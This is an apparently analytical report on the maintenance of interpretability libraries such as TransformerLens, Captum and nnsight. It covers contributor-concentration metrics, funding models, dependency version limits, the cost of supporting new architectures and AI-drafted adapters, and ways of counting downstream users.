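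In November 2024 Snyk counted 20 contributors to Wu and colleagues' pyvene, and treated any number above ten as a possible sign of a growing community. Snyk also listed a single maintainer on PyPI. If that person left, the other contributors could still propose changes but might be unable to publish the next version under the name pyvene. Snyk gave no commit counts, so we can't tell from its data whether the 20 shared the work or one of them did nearly all of it.

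### Two measures of concentration

The Development Distribution Score (DDS) measures how far a project depends on its most active committer:

DDS = 1 − (commits by the top committer ÷ all commits)

An extreme case on Ecosyste.ms is python-execution-trace, a small tool with two committers. One of them made 105 of its 106 commits, so its DDS is 1 − 105/106, or 0.009. Transformers is near the other end of the scale. In July 2025 Ecosyste.ms counted 16,380 commits by 2,809 people and gave it a DDS of 0.938, so the top committer had made about 6 per cent of the commits.

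DDS does not reflect how the rest of the commits are spread. Suppose two people each made half of the commits to one library, while in another library one person made half and 50 others made 1 per cent each. Both libraries score 0.5, but only the first has a second person who knows the code well. DDS also does not account for the size of a commit, so correcting a surname counts as much as adding a new kind of autoencoder. Ecosyste.ms leaves out merge commits, which record that a maintainer has accepted someone else's changes, so a maintainer who spends a month reviewing and merging other people's work may add nothing to her own count.

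The DDS also depends on the period it covers. Ecosyste.ms gives nltools, a package for analysing brain scans, a DDS of 0.643 over its whole history of 1,224 commits by 17 people. In the latest year of that record, one person made 20 of the 21 commits and another made the remaining one, so the score was 0.048. An auditor who looked only at the lifetime figure would think several people were sharing the work, when one person was doing almost all of it.

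The truck factor is the smallest number of people whose departure would leave most of the code without anyone who knows it. (The name comes from asking how many developers a truck would have to hit before the project was in trouble.) Avelino, Passos and colleagues (2016), in *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors*, estimate it from the commit history. For each file, they give every developer a knowledge score:

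score = 3.293 + 1.098 × F + 0.164 × D − 0.321 × ln(1 + A)

F is 1 if the developer created the file and 0 otherwise, D is the number of changes she has made to it, and A is the number of changes other people have made. She counts as an author of the file if her score is at least 3.293 and is more than 75 per cent of the highest score for that file. The program then removes the developer who is an author of the most files, and repeats this until more than half of the files have no author. The number of people removed is the truck factor. It was one or two for 65 per cent of the 133 popular GitHub projects examined.

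Suppose a founder creates a file and changes it ten times, and a successor then changes it 15 times. The founder scores 5.14 and the successor 4.98, so both count as authors. Once the successor has made 30 changes in total, the founder's score falls to 4.93 and the successor's rises to 7.44. The founder then has only 66 per cent of the highest score and no longer counts as an author.

The example also shows the measure's main weakness, which is that it ignores how long ago an author worked on the code. If nobody had touched the file since the founder left, she would still be its only author three years later, however much of it she had forgotten. An auditor should therefore check when each remaining author last made a commit. Like DDS, the truck factor also misses things that aren't in the commit history, such as who can publish to PyPI, who answers users' questions and who has money to keep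 working.

### Captum counted by address, person and employer

Ecosyste.ms collected Captum's commit counts around May 2025. It found 127 committers but lists individual counts only for the top 30 entries, which add up to 1,068 commits. The last of those entries has four commits, so each of the other 97 committers made between one and four, which puts the total between 1,165 and 1,456.

The largest entry is Vivek Miglani's, with 292 commits. This gives a DDS between 0.75 and 0.80, depending on the total number of commits. Miglani has another 49 commits under a second email address, and counting both entries as one person lowers the score to between 0.71 and 0.77. Fulton Wang also appears twice, so the 127 committers are at most 125 people.

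An auditor can also apply the formula to employers. Ecosyste.ms hides most of each email address but leaves the first and last letters of the domain. The top 30 committers made 1,068 commits, 987 of them from domains that start with "f" or "m" and end with "m", as fb.com and meta.com do. Other domains fit the same pattern, so this isn't proof. If the addresses do belong to Meta, its staff made at least two-thirds of all Captum commits.

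| Counted by | Largest contributor | Commits | DDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email address | Miglani's first address | 292 | 0.75 to 0.80 |
| Person | Miglani, both addresses | 341 | 0.71 to 0.77 |
| Employer | Meta, probably | At least 987 | 0.06 to 0.32 |

The employer score is lowest if all 97 of the smaller committers worked at Meta and highest if none of them did. Either way, Captum depends much more on Meta than on Miglani. Only five of the 127 committers used academic addresses, so universities probably couldn't take over quickly if Meta moved its engineers to other work.

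Captum depends moderately on particular people. The top three to six contributors account for half of the commits, depending on the true total. This count is only a rough substitute for the truck factor, because it doesn't show which files those people know.

The team also seems to have changed without harming the library. The 2020 paper on Captum has 11 authors, and people outside that list made 349 of the 1,068 commits by the top 30 contributors. Two of them, Oliver Aobo Yang and Zach Carmichael, rank third and fourth by commits. The paper's first author, Narine Kokhlikyan, ranks second by commits but isn't among the ten people who opened the most pull requests. Two-thirds of the pull requests counted were from a single year, so the count mostly reflects recent work. Most likely, Kokhlikyan did most of this work in earlier years and colleagues have taken over. But Meta's engineers can also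 send code to GitHub without opening a pull request, which may explain part of the difference.

### The other five libraries

For the other five libraries, the auditor will probably have to calculate DDS herself. The Ecosyste.ms record for nnsight has no commit statistics. Ecosyste.ms' February 2025 list of TransformerLens pull requests shows who opened six recent ones. Meyer opened four, and a user called degenfabian opened two. Six pull requests are too few for a score, and some of them are repeated attempts at the same small change.

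An analyst can count a library's commits in a few minutes. She downloads the repository with its full history and runs `git shortlog -sne --no-merges`, which lists each author's name, email address and number of commits. She then adds up the entries that belong to the same person and divides the largest sum by the total to get the top contributor's share. Running the command again with `--since="12 months ago"` lets her calculate the share for the latest year. She should report both shares and the number of commits behind each, because a share based on 21 commits can change a lot in a week.

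baukit has had no known push since February 2024, so the calculation for the latest year would divide by zero, and the entry should be left blank. SAELens automates its releases, and if a program makes a commit for each new version, it could be one of the most active committers. The auditor should exclude such accounts.

The names on project pages are weak evidence of who does the work. An older SAELens README names Bloom and Chanin as maintainers, and the baukit README names only Bau. Neither README shows how much of the code each person wrote or who still works on it.

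### Three handovers at TransformerLens

TransformerLens has the best-documented history of the six, because two of its maintainers wrote about how they took on the role. Nanda created the library to let researchers get from an idea to a result as quickly as possible and to help people enter the field without a job at a large company. Bloom was the maintainer by version 1.6.1, according to the library's PyPI page.

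Bloom was living on research grants. On his profile at Manifund, a website where donors fund individual projects, he described himself as "one of two current maintainers of TransformerLens". He received eight donations there, totaling $51,400, to study the internals of models that learn to act in simple simulated worlds. In a progress report to his donors, he covered two published posts, several negative results and a change of direction towards sparse autoencoders, but didn't mention his work on TransformerLens. He had also written a library for training sparse autoencoders, which probably became SAELens.

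At the end of March 2024, Bloom asked Bryce Meyer to become the main maintainer. In *TransformerLens 2.0*, Meyer introduces himself as a software engineer with nearly 15 years of experience and no background in research. He started part-time in April, when many pull requests had been waiting a long time for a reply. Within about a month, Meyer and the contributors had dealt with all of them and merged around 30, from around 20 people, but the list of open issues was still long.

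The backlog shows that a contributor count is a poor measure of resilience. Plenty of people were willing to write code for the library, but nobody had both the permission and the time to accept it. Once Meyer merged the backlog, the number of contributors would have risen. DDS may have risen too, because other people wrote the new commits and his merges didn't count. Both measures could have made the library look less dependent on one person in the same month that it came to depend on Meyer.

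Meyer also made changes that should make the library easier to hand on. One file had grown to almost 3,000 lines and held 18 classes (self-contained units of code), many of which relied on each other. He gave each class its own file. He separated the tests of single pieces of code from the tests of several pieces working together, so that failures would be easier to trace. He also set up a separate branch for unfinished work, because the documentation had been describing features that weren't yet in the PyPI version.

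In 2025 Meyer raised money to rebuild the way TransformerLens loads models. Manifund's *TransformerLens Bridge Funding* gives the budget as $10,000 for two months of his time and $3,000 for Fabian, whom he was mentoring. (Fabian may well be the degenfabian of the pull requests.) A total of $30,000 would have let Meyer manage the library for the rest of 2025. Nanda, who said he hadn't been involved in the library for a while, had suggested that Meyer apply and paid for two months himself. Another supporter called Meyer "the best possible owner", which was also a sign of how much the library depended on him. Meyer later reported that he had funding for full-time work until the end of the year.

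The next maintainer, Jonah Larson, was a former colleague of Meyer's. Larson (2026), in *TransformerLens 3.0*, says that they had worked together on several complex projects and that Meyer introduced him to the library. Larson followed the work on version 3.0 from the summer of 2025, began contributing that autumn, and became the main maintainer in February 2026, after Meyer needed to step back. He released 3.0 on 17 April, with a new system for loading models that Meyer had largely designed. Larson doesn't say why Meyer stepped back. The money for full-time work had run to the end of 2025, which may have been a reason, but there could be others.

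In June 2026, the credits in the TransformerLens README still left out Larson, although the top of the same page listed him. An auditor can better tell who is in charge by checking who has recently merged pull requests and published releases.

### Resilience or reliance on one person at a time

TransformerLens has survived the departure of its founder, which many projects don't. *On the Abandonment and Survival of Open Source Projects* (Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues, 2019) examined 1,932 popular GitHub projects and found that 315 had at some point lost all the developers in their truck factor. New core developers took over in 128 of these, or 41 per cent.

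The 41 per cent may be too optimistic for interpretability libraries. A popular project has many users who could take over, but a library from a single lab may have only a few dozen. TransformerLens is one of the more popular libraries in the field, so its survival is weak evidence about a smaller library's chances.

Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues also surveyed people who had rescued projects. Their main reason for getting involved was that they used the software themselves, and their main obstacles were a lack of time and the difficulty of getting permission to change the repository. The people in charge of TransformerLens dealt with both obstacles. Bloom and Meyer each invited a successor, so nobody had to wait for an absent owner to reply, and the repository moved from Nanda's personal account to a shared one around the time Meyer took over. Donors later paid for some of Meyer's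 time.

The usual motive was weaker, however. Meyer and Larson are software engineers, and neither took over because he needed the library for his own research. Meyer had to talk to about a dozen users to find out what they wanted. Many researchers use the library, and about 20 people contributed code in that first month, but the last two maintainers came through personal contacts. This worked twice, but it would fail if a maintainer left suddenly or didn't know a suitable engineer with time to spare.

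TransformerLens has probably both relied on roughly one person at a time since 2024 and been good at replacing that person. The second handover went better than the first. In 2024, pull requests had been piling up before Meyer arrived. In 2026, Larson had already contributed for several months, and Meyer was still around to answer his questions while he finished version 3.0.

Nanda had stopped working on the code, but he encouraged Meyer to apply for funding and provided some of it. Neither DDS nor the truck factor measures this kind of support, so a founder who gives it appears to have left the project, even though the project might have stalled without him.

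The next 50 merged pull requests would be a fair test of whether the library has become less dependent on one person. If Larson merges 48 of them, his departure would cause another gap. If three people each merge a fair number and at least two of them can publish releases, the library could lose any one of them without much trouble.

### Four ways of paying for maintenance

Meta appears to pay for most of the work on Captum through salaries. This is the most comfortable arrangement for the people doing the work, who don't have to apply for a grant every few months. A company can also replace an engineer who leaves, and the changes in Captum's team suggest that Meta has done so. But one manager's decision could end most of the work. Users would get no warning from the commit history, because commits would continue at the normal rate until the day the team moved to other work.

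Public research money pays for NDIF, and through it for much of the work on nnsight. The US National Science Foundation announced a grant of about $9 million for NDIF in 2024. That is several hundred times the $30,000 Meyer hoped to raise, but NDIF, unlike TransformerLens, has to run large models on expensive hardware. The work is also concentrated at Northeastern University, the affiliation of 19 of the 20 authors on Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues' paper about nnsight and NDIF.

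NDIF depends on a research grant and can't run for long without funding. If the grant ended, users with large models would lose the shared service. Researchers could still use nnsight with small models on their own computers, as long as somebody kept it compatible with new versions of PyTorch and Transformers.

pyvene and baukit come from university labs, and neither seems to have money set aside for its upkeep. Snyk's entry for pyvene has the word "No" next to "Funding". That most likely means only that the repository has no link for donations. Stanford presumably paid the people who wrote pyvene, but it paid them to do research or to study for a degree. The same people can maintain a library for as long as it helps with their next paper. When their research moves on, or a student graduates, the library loses its budget without anybody having decided to cut it.

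TransformerLens and SAELens have depended on donors and small organizations. Bloom cofounded Decode Research, which now owns the SAELens repository. He has since moved to the UK AI Security Institute, where he runs a team that studies model internals. Because an organization owns the repository, other people can manage it without his account.

Small grants can start quickly, and they let people like Meyer work on a library without joining a company or a university. But two months of funding is very little for software that people expect to use for years. Someone who relies on such grants has to spend part of her time applying for the next one, and a good engineer can easily find a steadier job. Meyer's budget was $10,000 for two months, equivalent to $60,000 a year.

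The supply of small grants is changing too. The Long-Term Future Fund, which supported many individual AI safety researchers, is closing down. It had made more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million, or a little over $40,000 each on average. EA Funds is replacing it with a Transformative AI Fund that will mainly support early-stage projects, usually with less than $150,000. Most maintainers would be happy with far less than that, but they would find it harder to qualify as early-stage. TransformerLens, for example, is four years old, and its most important work is keeping old features running.

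A maintainer can get around this by proposing something new. EA Funds will also consider new projects from existing organizations. Meyer asked on Manifund for money to build a new way of loading models, and offered to use anything left over for general support of the library. The new system was worth building, and it should reduce later maintenance. But a maintainer who needed money only for repairs would have had a harder time attracting donors, even if those repairs mattered more to the library's users.

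### Academic credit for upkeep

Researchers have a similar reason to prefer new tools. In *Scientific Software Production*, Howison and Herbsleb (2011) took a typical publication from each of three fields (high-energy physics, structural biology and microbiology) and traced where its software came from. They found that how developers were rewarded affected how willing they were to collaborate. Developers who are paid to provide a service can improve whatever their users need. A scientist who works for academic reputation is better off writing a separate program with her name on it and its own paper, because if she adds the same code to someone else's package, people may use it for years without citing her.

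Suppose a doctoral student needs a kind of edit that pyvene doesn't support. She could add it to pyvene, but she would have to learn how the library works, write tests and wait for a maintainer's review, all to become one of about 20 contributors. Or she could write her own library and publish a paper about it as first author. The second choice leaves the field with another library to maintain, but it is much better for her career.

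Turning a private tool into one that other people can rely on takes a lot of work. In *From Personal Tool to Community Resource*, Trainer, Chaihirunkarn and colleagues (2015) asked what that work is and who will do it. A scientist who writes code for herself can leave it undocumented and run it on a single computer. Other users need instructions, help with errors and some assurance that the next version won't break their code. Meyer spent his first month at TransformerLens mostly on work like this, which is very unlikely to lead to a conference paper. Callum McDougall, whose tutorials use the library, called maintaining such software "a neglected and difficult task" when he supported Meyer's funding request.

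nnsight may look like a counterexample. The paper by Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues appeared at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, in 2025, so engineers can get academic credit for infrastructure. But the authors earned that credit by introducing a new system. Somebody who joins the project in 2026 to repair it won't be on the paper.

Captum has the same gap between authors and maintainers. Yang and Carmichael aren't listed as authors on the 2020 paper, although only two people have made more commits. Not being authors probably matters less to them than it would to a student, because a company can reward its engineers with pay and promotion.

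TransformerLens is a clearer case. In June 2026, the suggested citation in its README still listed Neel Nanda and Joseph Bloom, with the year 2022. By then, Meyer had been the library's main maintainer for nearly two years, and Larson had released its largest update. A researcher who uses version 3.0 and follows the citation instructions credits neither of them. SAELens has done better, since its suggested citation has grown from two names to four.

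Better citations wouldn't solve the problem alone. Meyer and Larson are engineers, and a few hundred more citations wouldn't earn them a living. But being named in the citation, which takes one commit to the README, could influence a student who is deciding whether to spend the summer on pyvene or on a library of her own.

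## Tracing upstream dependencies and the cost of breakage

Whether the student joins pyvene or starts her own library, she will spend some of her time fixing code that other people's changes have broken. The developers of PyTorch and Transformers release new versions on their own schedules and can't test every library that depends on their code. Package metadata shows which packages' changes could affect a library. How much work those changes cause depends largely on how the library attaches to a model.

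### Drawing the upstream graph

A PyPI release normally lists the packages it depends on. The auditor draws an arrow from the library to each package on the list, and these arrows are the direct edges. She then repeats this for each of those packages, continuing until she reaches packages with no dependencies. The arrows she adds after the first round are the indirect edges.

DepScope's *transformer-lens* (2026), a metadata page for AI coding agents, lists 22 dependency entries for TransformerLens 3.1.0. numpy appears twice because its minimum version depends on the Python version, so the library has 21 direct dependencies. These include PyTorch and accelerate, which helps load Llama models. accelerate also depends on PyTorch, and a Python environment holds only one version of each package, so the installed PyTorch version has to satisfy the limits set by both TransformerLens and accelerate.

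The graph has grown with the library. Ecosyste.ms' *transformer-lens* record for version 1.0.0 names 11 packages, and its record for 1.14.0, a year later, names 15. (The 21 for version 3.1.0 may include optional packages, which DepScope doesn't mark.)

Most of these edges rarely cause trouble. A new version of tqdm, which draws progress bars, is unlikely to change anyone's results. The edges to PyTorch and Transformers are much riskier, according to TransformerLens' *AGENTS.md*, a file of instructions for AI coding agents. Major versions of PyTorch occasionally change the order in which hooks run, and any minor version of Transformers can rearrange the parts of a model that TransformerLens needs to find. The auditor should mark such edges on her graph, since the metadata lists all 21 the same way.

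Anyone tracing a library's dependencies can save time by installing it in an empty environment and running pipdeptree, which prints the installed packages as a tree. The result is only correct for that version of the library on that day, so they should record the version and the date.

### Reading version limits

Each metadata entry can also limit which versions are acceptable. For example, `torch>=1.10,<2.0` requires version 1.10 or later, but below 2.0. The operator `!=` excludes a single version. The limits for TransformerLens have changed considerably. The release dates below come from piwheels' *transformer-lens* (2025).

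| TransformerLens version | Date | PyTorch | Transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0.0 | 16 January 2023 | 1.10 or later, below 2.0 | 4.25.1 or later, below 5.0 |
| 1.14.0 | 28 January 2024 | 1.10 or later, except 2.0 and 2.1.0 | 4.34 or later |
| Development code | September 2026 | 2.6 or later | 5.4.0 or later |

TransformerLens 1.0.0 set an upper limit on the PyTorch version that excluded PyTorch 2.0, which came out two months later, in March 2023. Anyone who wanted to use both had to wait for a new release of TransformerLens. The developers had replaced that limit by version 1.14.0. They later added another upper limit on PyTorch and removed it in version 2.14.1, on 18 February 2025.

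A tight version limit helps people reproduce old results. If a researcher installs version 1.0.0 today, pip has to choose versions of PyTorch below 2.0 and Transformers below 5.0, which are close to what the original experimenter used. But she can't load a model that needs Transformers 5 or install the library alongside another package that requires that version.

A loose limit on the Transformers version lets users run new models as soon as Transformers supports them, but it also lets in untested changes. TransformerLens 1.14.0 sets no upper limit, so pip can now install it with a version of Transformers published two years later. Transformers 5 removed `TRANSFORMERS_CACHE`, a setting TransformerLens had relied on to find downloaded models, so 1.14.0 may well fail on import. The older 1.0.0 may be easier to run today, if the researcher can still find a suitable version of Python.

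Developers can avoid part of this trade-off with a lock file, which records the exact version of every direct and indirect dependency. In June 2026, *Update locked PyTorch version to 2.10.0* (danra, 2026) proposed a new lock file for TransformerLens. PyTorch 2.12.1 was already available, but danra stopped at 2.10.0 because the torchvision package that came with 2.11.0 broke some tests. torchvision isn't among the 21 direct dependencies, so an auditor who mapped only those would have missed the cause.

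The lock file fixes dependency versions for people who develop TransformerLens, while pip users can get any versions within the looser published limits. This seems the best arrangement for a library, as long as researchers publish their own lock files with their papers. Otherwise, readers have to guess which versions, from a range spanning several years, produced the results.

### Four designs and the upkeep they create

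TransformerLens 1 and 2 reimplemented every model using a single transformer implementation, with options for the differences between models. The loader then copied in the trained weights. Researchers could switch models by changing a name, and their analysis code would still work. But the shared code was hard to read, according to TransformerLens' *Getting Started*, and somebody had to add each new architecture and check it against the original.

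When Meyer took over TransformerLens in 2024, he heard that many people didn't know how to add a model and that it was hard to make sure the library's logits (the scores for possible next tokens) matched Hugging Face's. According to the commit history, six people worked on support for the OLMo family of models, across at least three pull requests. They had to correct the type of normalization in one model and move the normalization to a different place in another.

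TransformerBridge, the loader introduced in version 3.0, instead runs Hugging Face's own code and attaches hooks to it. Each architecture needs an adapter, a file that maps Hugging Face's names for a model's parts to the library's shared names. An adapter takes less work than a reimplementation because nobody has to rewrite the model's calculations.

nnsight also wraps the original model, but it accepts any PyTorch module and needs no adapter, so users have to deal with each model's own names for its parts. (nnterp supplies shared names for nnsight, and its developer has to keep them up to date.)

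Wrapping exposes users to changes in the original code. The PyPI page for nnsight 0.8.4 describes the output of a GPT-2 layer as a plain tensor and no longer as a tuple, most likely because Transformers changed. Old scripts can now make the silent `output[0]` mistake described earlier. A script that sets `output[0]` to zero for a batch of eight prompts would edit only the first, and a researcher who tested it on a single prompt wouldn't notice.

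pyvene's configured edits are meant to work on any PyTorch model, but its developers have also added built-in support for some, so the upkeep is probably somewhere between that of nnsight and TransformerBridge. baukit does the least. Bau has no list of models to maintain, but every user has to find the right names and handle whatever the layer returns.

| Design | Library | Maintainers' work for a new architecture | Main upstream risk |
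|---|---|---|---|
| Reimplementation | TransformerLens 1 and 2 | Rewrite the model and check its outputs | The copy differs from the original |
| Wrapper with adapters | TransformerBridge | Write and test an adapter | Transformers rearranges or renames a part |
| Wrapper without adapters | nnsight | Usually none | Users' scripts rely on old names or output types |
| Configured edits | pyvene | None, or new built-in settings | Built-in settings go out of date |
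| Thin hooks | baukit | None | Users' scripts rely on old names or output types |

### The cost of 30 new architectures a year

Suppose that 30 architectures worth studying appear each year. New models arrive quickly. *LLM Architecture Gallery Changelog* (Raschka, 2026) lists five added in the eight days to 17 November 2026, though some may share an architecture.

Suppose also that a reimplementation takes five days and an adapter takes one. Adapters need more repairs when Transformers changes. According to Releasebot's *transformers Updates & Release Notes* (2026), Transformers reached version 5.22.0 on 29 October, nine months after 5.0.0, or about 30 minor versions a year. If each takes half a day to test, and repairs take another ten days, the maintainers need 25 days a year. The other two designs in the table get five days each. All these working times are guesses, but they don't have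 to be exact for this comparison.

| Work per new architecture | Days on new architectures | Days on upstream changes | Maintainers' total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reimplementation, 5 days | 150 | 5 | 155 |
| Adapter, 1 day | 30 | 25 | 55 |
| Nothing | 0 | 5 | 5 |

At $5,000 a month, the rate in Meyer's funding request, and 22 working days a month, reimplementation would cost about $35,000 a year and adapters about $12,500. A maintainer with only 55 days a year could reimplement ten of the 30 architectures, so the backlog would grow by 20 every year. This is roughly what happened to TransformerLens 2, where Larson says open requests for specific models kept increasing.

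When a library does nothing for new architectures, its users do some of the work instead. If 100 research groups each study three new architectures a year, and spend an hour on each finding names and checking outputs, they use about 38 working days in total. Adding the maintainers' five days gives 43, still less than the 55 days for adapters. With 200 groups, the total is 80 days. On these assumptions, adapters save the field time when more than about 130 groups use the library, so they make more sense for TransformerLens than for a small library from one lab.

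### What changed in TransformerLens 3.0

In his 2.0 announcement, Meyer listed three ways to support more models: a general wrapper for Hugging Face models, plugins that others could publish, and a more modular version of the existing approach. He thought it "very likely" that none of them would be the eventual solution. TransformerLens now has the first two. TransformerBridge is the wrapper, and TransformerLens' *External Architecture Adapter Registration* describes how to load an adapter from an outside package without forking the library.

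Larson compares "roughly two dozen model families" at version 2.0 with 48 architectures at 3.0. The comparison may slightly overstate the growth, because one family can include two architectures. Qwen, for example, has separate text and image architectures.

His other figure, 9,000 models, mostly reflects how many variants people have uploaded to Hugging Face. A single adapter covers every GPT-2 variant, for example, and the 48 adapters cover nearly 190 models each on average. Larson points readers to a separate list of the models that have passed end-to-end checks. He also calls support for Mamba models, which work differently from transformers, a rough proof of concept. In June 2026 the TransformerLens README still listed them as outside the main verification suite, though they had 81 tests of their own.

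Version 3.0 removed two features that Meyer had marked for removal in 2024. The new loader also lacked four options from the old one, including `n_devices`, which spread a model over several graphics cards. By about August 2026, the developers were working to restore loading across several cards.

The old loader, `HookedTransformer`, will keep working throughout version 3. Larson intends to remove it in version 4, but he hasn't made that official. Researchers who need only the older models can stay with it for now. But by September 2026 the developers had set aside its acceptance tests, which check the loader from end to end, so a change could break it without anyone noticing. Old hook names and short model names such as "gpt2" also still work, but may disappear in version 4.

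### How a new default can change an old experiment

The old TransformerLens loader altered a model's weights by default to make them easier to analyze, while the new one leaves them as Hugging Face published them. According to the migration guide, this is the biggest change in behavior, and it can affect an experiment that otherwise runs normally.

One of the alterations affects normalization. Before a model scores the next token, it rescales the activation to a standard size and multiplies each number by a learned factor. The old loader folded those factors into the weights of the next step. This changes the weights that a researcher reads without affecting the model's predictions.

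Suppose she wants to know which of two parts of a model contributed more to the answer "Paris". To keep the arithmetic short, assume each activation has two numbers and the standard rescaling has already happened. Part A contributes (2, 0) and part B contributes (0, 3). The weights for "Paris" are (1, 1), and the learned factors are (2, 0.5).

- With the factors folded in, the weights become (2, 0.5). A contributes 2 × 2 = 4 and B contributes 3 × 0.5 = 1.5, so A matters more.
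- With the raw weights, a script that ignores the factors gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 3, so B seems to matter more.

The model gives "Paris" a score of 5.5 in both cases. The researcher would see the usual answer and no error message, but her conclusion about the two parts would be wrong. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode* warns that raw weights give wrong results for this kind of analysis, called direct logit attribution.

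The old loader also centered the logits by subtracting their average. If a model gives three possible tokens scores of 12, 10 and 8, centering makes them 2, 0 and −2. The ranking and the probabilities stay the same, but a script that counts scores above 5 would find three tokens with the new loader and none with the old one.

The Colosseum experiment should be safe, because it replaces a whole layer's output and compares the model's answers. It is riskier to zero the output of an attention head, a part of a layer that copies information between positions. A head may add a fixed amount, called a value bias, to whatever it copies. The old loader moved this bias out of the head, so it remained when a researcher zeroed the head. With raw weights, zeroing the head also removes the bias, so the head may appear more or less important than before.

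To get the old behavior back, the researcher calls `enable_compatibility_mode()` once after loading the model. Calling it again repeats some of its changes, and only reloading the model restores the raw weights. A few models still behave differently. In OLMo 2, for example, some old hook names read the activation at a different point, and in DeepSeek V2 and V3 some old hook names don't exist.

The documentation is inconsistent about whether the old hook names work without compatibility mode. The migration guide uses one on a newly loaded model, but the page on compatibility mode lists them as available only after the mode is enabled. A researcher who wants the old names and raw weights can set `no_processing=True`, which should work in either case.

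In a mixture-of-experts model, a small network sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, and a tiny rounding error can change which ones it picks. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* therefore recommends skipping compatibility mode's weight alterations for these models. For an old experiment on GPT-2, though, the researcher should turn the mode on, run ten prompts through both loaders, and compare the intermediate results as well as the answers.

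### The move to Transformers 5

Hugging Face published Transformers 5.0.0 on 26 January 2026, according to its *release notes* (2026). It was the first major version in five years and included 1,200 commits made since the previous minor version. The developers removed many old features and changed how the library loads weights and splits text into tokens.

TransformerLens needed repairs in many places because the Transformers library had changed how it turned batches of tokens back into text, moved a setting for how models represent word positions, and changed the shape of the scores in mixture-of-experts models. The first TransformerLens update for Transformers 5, from around March 2026, still supported version 4. By September TransformerLens required at least version 5.4.0, so its development code had worked with both major versions for at most about six months.

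Later minor versions of Transformers have also broken existing code. Hugging Face's *Release v5.8.0* lists the removal of support for Apex, an add-on for faster training, as a breaking change. DepScope lists another, the removal of the `cache_position` argument from most major models. Under semantic versioning, changes like these belong in version 6. A library that allows any Transformers version below 6 can therefore still break.

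The other libraries had moved at different speeds by November 2026:

| Library | Latest known work | What this implies for Transformers 5 |
|---|---|---|
| TransformerLens | Development code, September 2026 | Requires 5.4.0 or later |
| nnsight | 0.8.4, by 23 November 2026 | New enough for its developers to have adapted it, but the supported versions need checking |
| Captum | 0.9.0, April 2026 | Little effect on most methods, which need only PyTorch |
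| SAELens | 6.20.1, October 2025 | Unknown, because the record ends before version 5 |
| pyvene | 0.1.8, about May 2025 | No release since version 5 came out |
| baukit | Last known push, February 2024 | `Trace` may be unaffected, but the dataset code is at risk |

pyvene and baukit may still work, since a library can be compatible with a version its developers never saw. But nobody seems to have published a repair for either, and a user who finds a problem may have to fix it herself or stay with Transformers 4. That would also prevent her from installing the current TransformerLens code in the same environment.

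### Adapters drafted by Claude

In April 2026, Larson announced that he was building a tool that would use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to draft adapters. The developers added such a tool around July. A contributor types `/add-model-support` and the name of a model, and Claude follows the library's instructions for writing and testing an adapter. The instructions forbid Claude to claim that a test passed without running it, or to skip a failing test.

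The first large result came around August, in a set of changes titled "Architecture Gaps Fable Sweep". It contains more than 35 adapters, each with Claude Fable 5 credited as a co-author. The adapters cover translation models, models that take images or sound, and the original GPT from 2018. By comparison, version 3.0 launched with 48 architectures after more than a year of work.

The work also exposed bugs in the existing code. One left parts of TransformerBridge in training mode, so dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a model during training, could also run during experiments and the same prompt could give different results. Another stopped the library from loading MPT models in their current format because their class name was capitalized differently. The registry listed 11 MPT models as verified, but the existing test missed the bug because it built its model directly instead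 of using the faulty lookup.

Many of the new adapters have been tested only on tiny models, often with random weights. The MiniMax-M2 adapter, for instance, was tested on a miniature version of the model, which has more than 100 billion parameters at full size. The outputs matched Hugging Face's exactly. This is good evidence that the adapter connects the right parts, but a match is easier to achieve than it was with a reimplementation because TransformerBridge runs Hugging Face's code. The developers registered the full-size model as unverified until someone runs it on larger hardware.

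Some low scores also need human review. The adapter for M2M100, a translation model, scored 38.6 out of 100 for text quality. According to the commit message, which credits Claude as co-author, the score was low because the test didn't specify a target language, and the output was identical to Hugging Face's. This explanation is convincing, but a reviewer should still check it, since Claude helped write the adapter and may also have written the explanation.

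Around the same time, a contributor working with Claude Sonnet 4.6 added code to load saved files for an analysis tool. The first version used the field name `n_prompts`, but the field is named `n_done` in real files. Larson's review led to several corrections, including a new test based on the real format.

So the plan has largely worked for drafting, and testing and review now take up more of the effort. In the cost example, suppose Claude cuts the human work on each adapter from a day to a quarter of a day, so that the 30 new architectures take 7.5 days instead of 30. If the library soon has twice as many adapters, and repairs after Transformers updates rise from ten days to 20, the maintainers still need about 43 days a year, down from 55. They would save much more if Claude could also make those repairs. A failing test after an update gives it a clearer target than a new model does.

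## Counting downstream dependents

By the estimate above, adapters save time across the field once about 130 research groups use a library. Nobody publishes the number of groups, so an auditor has to instead count downstream dependents, which are the packages, repositories and papers' code that need the library to run. The count can differ tenfold between sources, and some libraries have no published count.

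### Four layers of reuse

Suppose a student writes a notebook that uses TransformerLens, puts it on GitHub and publishes a paper about the results. The notebook installs TransformerLens in its first cell, so her repository has no dependency file, and she hasn't published a package. Her code would fail without the library, but no registry would list it as a dependent. To catch cases like this, an auditor has to search repositories, undeclared imports and papers as well as published packages.

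Published packages are the easiest dependents to count, because services such as deps.dev reverse the dependency lists on PyPI to show which packages depend on a given library. The auditor can also search the copy of PyPI's metadata on Google BigQuery, a database service, for every package whose latest release lists `transformer-lens` as a dependency. This takes longer, but it lets her read any conditions attached to each dependency.

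Many repositories that never become packages still list their dependencies in a file such as `requirements.txt` or `pyproject.toml`, and both GitHub and Ecosyste.ms scan these files. Lock files can inflate the resulting counts of dependents. For example, *auto-circuit*, listed on Ecosyste.ms, is a tool for finding the parts of a model that do a task. Its author chose a short list of dependencies, including TransformerLens, but its lock file lists 163. A scanner that treats both files alike would count auto-circuit as a dependent of many packages its author never chose.

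Finding undeclared imports requires a text search of public code for each name a library is imported under. TransformerLens is `transformer-lens` on PyPI, but Python code imports it as `transformer_lens`, or as `easy_transformer` in older projects. The auditor should exclude forks and count repositories instead of files, since one project may import a library in 50 places.

Papers are the hardest dependents to count, because a citation doesn't prove use. Wu and colleagues cited baukit and TransformerLens in a paper about their own alternative. Stanford NLP's *pyreft*, a library for fine-tuning language models by editing their activations, asks its users to cite pyvene as well, so some people who cite pyvene may never have called it directly. baukit's README doesn't suggest any citation.

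A random sample of papers with public code would give a better estimate. If 30 of 100 such papers import TransformerLens, the true share is probably between 21 and 39 per cent. Only four of the 17 workshop papers mentioned earlier had a code link, and at that rate the auditor would have to look through about 425 papers to find 100 with code.
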